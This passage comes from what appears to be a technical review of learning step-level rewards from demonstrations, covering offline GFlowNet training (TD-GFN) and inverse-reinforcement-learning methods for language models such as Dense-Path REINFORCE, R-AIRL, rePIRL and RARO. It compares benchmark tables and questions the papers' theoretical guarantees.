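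The other task was to design molecules that bind to the protein soluble epoxide hydrolase by joining fragments from a set of 105. A moderately trained GFlowNet supplied 1,500 trajectories. The table gives averages over three random seeds for the best of 5,000 generated molecules. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more varied molecules.

| Generator | Best 100 | Best 1,000 | Similarity within best 100 | Trajectories to converge |
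|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet that supplied the data | 7.220 | 6.504 | – | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 7.223 | 6.459 | – | – |
| GFlowNet on recorded trajectories only | 7.198 | 6.474 | 0.521 | 60,300 |
| COFlowNet with quantile matching | 7.296 | 6.638 | 0.526 | 44,230 |
| GFlowNet trained on a proxy | 7.281 | 6.636 | 0.665 | 437,350 |
| GFlowNet trained on the judging model | 7.408 | 6.801 | 0.615 | 441,410 |
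| TD-GFN | 7.450 | 6.810 | 0.531 | 27,490 |

TD-GFN beat the proxy by 0.17 on the best 100 molecules. This lead is several times TD-GFN's standard deviation across seeds (0.037) and about two and a half times the proxy's (0.067), although three seeds are few. TD-GFN's molecules were also more varied. It took 0.1 hours to prepare and 0.2 hours to train, against 10 and 4 hours for the proxy. Based on the table, it needed about 16 times fewer trajectories than the proxy-trained generator, not 20 times fewer as the paper's text states.

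TD-GFN even scored slightly higher than the generator trained directly on the judging model. If both had matched their target exactly, TD-GFN should have had no advantage. Either the other generator had not fully learned its target, or TD-GFN favours high-scoring molecules more than the target does. An average over the best 100 can't distinguish these explanations, because favouring high-scoring molecules too much also raises that average.

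The judge was itself a terminal reward model, trained on 300,000 molecules. The judge in the peptide task was also a terminal reward model. A high score means that the larger model predicts a high reward for a molecule, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement. The result also shows only that a model trained on 1,500 molecules is a poor substitute for one trained on 300,000, not that terminal reward models are a bad idea. In COFlowNet's tests, where the smallest molecule dataset had about 14,000 examples, the proxy was harder to beat.

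Another test used film ratings from MovieLens to generate lists of six films. Each list can be built in 720 orders, so the graph is far from a tree. TD-GFN's lists had an average score of 1.988, compared with 1.787 for COFlowNet and 2.092 for a generator with access to the true scores. TD-GFN's lists also included 187 different films, compared with 119 for COFlowNet and 114 for the generator with the true scores. The test did not include a proxy-trained generator.

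### Which parts do the work

Chen and colleagues removed parts of TD-GFN one at a time, but only on Hypergrid. Drawing trajectories in proportion to their scores made little difference with expert data but a large difference with the Bad data. On the mixed data, results got worse when they removed pruning, chose backward routes with equal probability, or pruned only the edges missing from the dataset. The inferred scores therefore contain useful information beyond which steps the demonstrator took.

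The method was not very sensitive to K, which was 7 on Hypergrid, 2 for peptides and 1 for molecules. By a standard inequality, at most 1/(1 + K²) of any set of numbers can lie more than K standard deviations below their mean. With K = 7, pruning therefore removes at most 2% of the steps the learner would take, although it can remove a much larger share of the steps the learner would avoid. The rule for choosing K uses no scores and picks the value that keeps the most recorded steps relative to random ones.

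Chen and colleagues also tried adding the edge scores to the generator's preferences instead of pruning with them. This worked less well, and the results depended heavily on how much weight the scores got. They suspect that adding the scores requires accurate values, while pruning only requires a rough division between bad steps and the rest. This fits the finding that shaping and imperfect training make the values hard to interpret.

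The recorded routes also mattered. One test kept the same finished grid cells but replaced the recorded trajectories with new ones. TD-GFN did very poorly when the new trajectories were built by stepping backward to a random parent each time. It did better when a hand-written rule avoided the low-scoring middle of the grid, but still not as well as with the original routes. A laboratory database often lists molecules and measurements without a meaningful order of construction. A terminal reward model can learn directly from such a list, while TD-GFN would need someone to supply plausible routes, unless the graph is a tree and each molecule has only one route.

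### What the comparison leaves open

Both methods had the same scores, so these results don't show that IRL works better than using scores. TD-GFN uses the scores to reweight the recorded data, choose which objects to train on and train the flows. The proxy-trained generator may have done worse because it lacked the replay of good recorded objects or the smaller graph, and both could be combined with a proxy. Without a test of that combination, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from replacing the terminal reward model.

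TD-GFN also has to predict the scores of new objects. The flow into a finished object should equal its score, so when the network assigns a flow to a molecule that isn't in the dataset, it implicitly predicts that molecule's score. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the flow network acts as an implicit reward model for edges. TD-GFN doesn't train on these predictions, so their errors don't feed back into the loss, but the generator still relies on them whenever it builds a new object.

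The data also favoured the method, because the demonstrators on Hypergrid and in the molecule task were GFlowNets, whose behaviour roughly fitted the model that IRL assumes. Chen and colleagues intend the method for laboratories where scoring one candidate can take weeks, and the chemists there may instead choose their steps out of habit or convenience. No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, and related work from that year addresses other problems. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* improves exploration when the generator can still get scores. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) uses "offline" to mean that a separate policy collects the trajectories, and its method infers no step rewards from them.

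## Step rewards from demonstrations in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can treat this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the text, so the transitions are deterministic and known. The process ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, so future rewards need no discount.

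A text can be built from left to right in only one way, so the process is a tree. As in the running example, the demonstrator's behaviour determines each answer's total reward up to a constant, but not how that total divides among the tokens.

The data are also very sparse. A model may choose among 100,000 tokens at each step, and a 500-token answer passes through 500 states, nearly all of which appear only once in the dataset. Counting therefore can't give the choice probabilities, and the estimates depend on how well the network generalises from similar texts.

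### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Developers usually learn from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give high probability to the tokens in the demonstrations. This is behaviour cloning, and so is IQ-Learn without its regulariser. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, conclude that SFT learns a reward as well as a policy. They treat the network's raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, as action values Q. Then

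log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

so the log-probability of each token is its reward plus potential shaping. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already connected the two methods, but it kept an extra term that ties the values of successive states together. Its training therefore differs from SFT, and it reports better performance and more diverse text.

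The equivalence is correct, but we can learn little from it about what the demonstrator wanted. The formula of Cao and colleagues shows that the log-probabilities of any policy form a reward that explains that policy. To separate r from the shaping, we would need V, which SFT doesn't determine.

This reward, log π_SFT, also provides no signal for improving the fine-tuned model. With the usual entropy bonus, the model is already soft-optimal for this reward. Without the bonus, training would push the model towards its single most probable answer. This would favour short answers because log-probabilities, like the log D version of GAIL's reward, are never positive.

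Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under π_ref, a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)

This subtraction isn't potential shaping, so it can change which answers are best. The new reward is positive for tokens that the second half of training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely.

The running example shows the effect if we count the two routes to y as different texts. Suppose the final model matches the demonstrator, and the checkpoint's probabilities are halfway between the demonstrator's and an even choice.

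| Step | Checkpoint | Final model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → A | 56.3% | 62.5% | 0.11 |
| start → B | 43.8% | 37.5% | −0.15 |
| A → x | 65.0% | 80.0% | 0.21 |
| A → y | 35.0% | 20.0% | −0.56 |
| B → y | 41.7% | 33.3% | −0.22 |
| B → z | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.13 |

If we train the final model on this reward, with a penalty of weight 1 on its divergence from where it started, it produces x 63% of the time. This continues the trend from 25% under uniform choice to 37% at the checkpoint and 50% in the final model. The extra training may well help if fine-tuning was already improving the model. But the reward is zero for a good habit that the model had fully learned by the halfway point, and positive for anything it overfitted later.

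Li and colleagues illustrate the reward with a single example, a question about overtime pay. They inserted an error into a correct answer by changing a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards for most of the other tokens barely changed.

### The same reward, paid at the end

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) explains that further training might help because SFT only uses the demonstrator's texts, while reinforcement learning uses texts the model itself produces. Li and colleagues tested this on four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset of answers written largely by other language models. They then trained it further on the same prompts with the reward r̂, using REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. They call the result Dense-Path REINFORCE.

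The most informative baseline uses the same reward but gives the total only at the end of the text. The table shows the average win rate against the SFT model on three instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4o, and the score from 1 to 10 on a fourth, MT-Bench.

| Base model | Win rate, paid at end | Win rate, paid per token | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, paid at end | MT-Bench, paid per token |
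|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 61.9% | 5.74 | 5.96 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8% | 57.4% | 6.83 | 7.09 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 60.3% | 5.23 | 5.14 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.7% | 64.1% | 5.32 | 5.48 | 5.54 |

Assigning the reward per token did better every time, but on three of the four models it added only one to three points to the win rate. Most of the gain over SFT came from the reward itself, regardless of how it was assigned.

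In theory, the model should learn the same thing from both versions. REINFORCE multiplies the update for each token by the sum of the rewards that follow it, or by the whole total if the reward comes at the end. These two multipliers differ by the reward from earlier tokens, which is already fixed when the model chooses the current one, so it adds noise to the update but doesn't change its average. In the running example, choosing x over y at A gains 0.77 under both versions.

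The gap must therefore come from noise or from implementation details, such as limits on the size of each update. On Mistral, giving the reward at the end made the model worse than SFT, which suggests this training run went wrong. Li and colleagues used the same settings for every model and give no error bars, so we can't tell whether tuning would have fixed it.

In another of their tests, adding the values V back into the reward lowered win rates by 2 to 9 points, even though this is potential shaping and so shouldn't change the average update either. Leaving out the checkpoint lowered win rates to between 40% and 51%, so the SFT model's log-probabilities alone were no use as a reward.

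The method beat SPIN and GSIL, which also use only demonstrations, on every win rate. The experiment didn't include a separately trained outcome model or verified answers, so it doesn't show how token rewards compare with either.

### Two guarantees that promise little

Li and colleagues also prove a stability theorem, which is meant to show that an accurate policy gives an even more accurate reward:

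‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ) · ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the policy and the demonstrator make each transition, and r̂(π) is the reward that maximizes the separation between them minus a penalty ψ. The constant μ measures how strongly ψ curves. But SFT is equivalent to IQ-Learn only without such a penalty, and then μ is zero and the bound is infinite.

The reference reward r* isn't the demonstrator's reward either. The proof assumes that the policy matches the demonstrator at the solution, which leaves r* at the minimum of ψ. If ψ penalises squared rewards, r* is zero for every token. The theorem then implies that the reward approaches zero as imitation improves, which is the vanishing signal of GAIL. The theorem also contradicts itself in most cases, because a policy that is soft-optimal for a reward of zero chooses tokens at random, and so can't match a demonstrator who doesn't.

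Their other guarantee concerns improvement. If training raises the expected total of r̂ by m, the expected total of the true reward r changes by at least

m − 2H · max|r − r̂|

where H is the maximum number of tokens. With 500 tokens and an error of only 0.01 per token, the subtracted term is 10, so training would have to raise the total of r̂ by more than 10 before the theorem promised any improvement. The error is also a maximum over every possible token in every possible text, which nobody can measure.

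### Rewards for reasoning

Maths and science questions have checkable answers, which allows a harder test. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a critic to score the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Their method is called R-AIRL, but it resembles GAIL more than AIRL because it leaves the policy's probabilities out of the discriminator.

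It also changes the classes the critic has to distinguish, because a critic that separated expert texts from the model's texts could rely on writing style. The positive examples are expert texts plus any of the model's texts that reach the same final answer as the expert. The negative examples are the model's other texts and expert texts with errors added. As in *DrS*, the two classes stay different as the policy improves.

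This means the method uses outcome labels, even though Fanconi and colleagues describe it as learning from demonstrations only. When the expert's answer is right, checking whether another answer matches it is the same as checking whether that answer is right. In a test on grade-school maths with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 56% with the labels and 31% without them.

The critic has three versions. The end-only version scores just the last token, which makes it a learned outcome model. Another scores every 15th token, and the third scores every token. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from SFT and from training on verified final answers.

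| Dataset and model | Verified answer | SFT | End-only | Every 15 tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 83.3 | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 91.6 | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects), Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 48.4 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
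| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 57.1 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| MedReason (medicine), Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 82.8 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

Verified answers gave the best results in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 3 points over the best alternative. Scoring every token beat the end-only critic in only two comparisons, by half a point or less, and on one model it did 47 points worse. By these figures, the end-only critic was the best of the three versions in six cases, not the seven given in the paper's text.

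No version used token-level credit to train the policy, so these results don't show that such credit is useless. The algorithm averages the critic's scores over each answer, compares this average with those of other answers to the same question, and rewards or penalises every token in the answer equally.

That average is also odd because the critic's score is closer to a value than to a step reward. The critic sees only the text up to the current token, so its score reflects the chance that a text starting this way will turn out well. Averaging these scores can rank a text with a mistake above a correct one. For example, a 100-token text that scores 2 for its first 80 tokens and −2 for the rest, after a mistake, averages 1.2, while a correct text that scores 0 for 80 tokens and 3 for the last 20 averages only 0.6. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability of the every-token version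 to the critic's errors, which make the policy's reward noisier, but this averaging could cause problems even with a perfect critic.

The critic was more reliable for choosing among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers improved accuracy in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17 points, was for the model that had collapsed to 38%, but it reached only 56%, still well below SFT. Choosing the most common answer became more competitive with more samples, and a vote weighted by the critic's scores worked best overall.

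Locating errors is the only use that needs scores within the text. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the largest drop in score from one token to the next. For the critic that scores every token, the largest drop was within one token of the error in 48 to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 12% by chance. The paper's headline figure of 86% is for the critic that scores every 15 tokens, where chance gives 56%.

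The drop works better than the raw score because it measures a change in value, much as an advantage does. But the critic had trained on texts with the same kinds of inserted errors, so the test doesn't show how well it would find mistakes that models make naturally. The paper gives only individual examples for those mistakes.

### Adding step rewards to verified answers

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small inferred step reward to the verified reward. Its demonstrations are four solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each of 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 coding problems. A reward model learns to score these solutions higher than the policy's own, while the policy trains on the verified result plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the average step score.

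The reward model's training follows maximum-entropy IRL, which should compare the expert with a soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Finding that policy would take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues use the current policy's solutions and weight each one by exp(total reward)/π(solution). These weights can vary wildly for long texts. If two solutions have the same reward but their log-probabilities differ by 20, the less likely one gets almost 500 million times the weight. Even so, using the weights worked better than replacing them with extra policy updates.

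The next table gives average accuracy on five maths and two coding benchmarks. RLOO, the outcome-only method, compares each answer's result with the average result of the other answers to the same question. PRIME learns implicit step rewards from outcomes while the policy trains. Math-Shepherd scores a step by how often its continuations succeed, and RL Tango trains a second language model to score steps.

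| Method | Maths, 3B model | Coding, 3B model | Maths, 4B model | Coding, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| RL Tango | 30.2 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO, verified answers only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

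rePIRL had the best average in every column, while the older step rewards sometimes did worse than verified answers alone. Its lead over RLOO in maths with the 3B model is 1.8 points (the paper's text says 2.8). About three quarters of that comes from AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, where rePIRL solved three and RLOO one. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem instead of taking one, the lead shrank to 0.7 points for the 3B model and 1.2 for the 4B model. The coding gains are larger but come mostly from LeetCode problems.

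Much of the benefit also depends on using verified answers to train the reward model. The algorithm treats the policy's correct solutions as extra expert solutions and uses only the incorrect ones as negative examples. Without the extra expert solutions, the 3B model's average maths score fell to 31.7, the same as RLOO's.

Training the 3B model on the step reward alone, without the verified result, still raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 46.0% to 59.6%, compared with 63.6% for RLOO. On problems that the 4B model initially failed, the step reward produced early progress, while verified answers gave the model little to learn from. Step rewards should help most on such problems, because an outcome reward that is always zero gives no way to distinguish one attempt from another.

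Maths training for the 3B model took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 for RLOO and 14.6 for PRIME. The 13.3 hours do not include collecting the expert solutions.

Given a model that scores whole reasoning steps, one can also split each score among the step's tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) does this by estimating how much replacing each token with a blank would change the score. This avoids training a separate token-level model, but any error in the original score carries over to the tokens.

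### Comparing whole answers

RARO, the method in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), rewards whole answers instead of individual steps. A critic is given a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives 1 for a correct choice and, in the maths tests, 0.55 for a tie. The policy receives 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The same language model acts as both critic and policy.

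The tie option addresses GAIL's vanishing signal, which would cause a critic that judges single answers to give the policy random rewards. When the critic can declare a tie, the policy gets a steady reward for matching the expert. In the DeepMath experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and judging answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

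| Task and model size | SFT | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Verified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO clearly beats the other methods that lack a verifier, but on DeepMath it trails training on verified answers by 7 to 10 points. Its critic comes close to checking answers. In a Countdown puzzle, it can do the arithmetic to check whether an expression equals 24. The DeepMath demonstrations contain only the correct answers, because Cai and colleagues discarded the worked solutions. The critic therefore can't distinguish the model's answer from the demonstration unless the two differ, in which case it can try to work out which is right.

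Poetry is a better test of learning without a verifier. GPT-5 judged the 7B model's poems better than the human originals 25% of the time, compared with 6% for SFT. Training was less stable on this task, and the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated.

Each RARO training step took 15% longer than with verified answers on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO also needed more training steps. But its critic can also pick the best of several answers through a knockout tournament, which raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath to 68.4% with 16 answers per question. Since RARO never scores individual reasoning steps, its results can't show whether dense rewards would have done better or worse.

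The critic writes out reasons for its choices, but Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from them, and the critic's preferences can change greatly during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) makes the reward easier to inspect by building it from a few features of the whole response. A simple discriminator learns their weights by comparing demonstrations with the model's own responses. The reward improved both base models and models already trained with SFT, but it too scores only finished answers.
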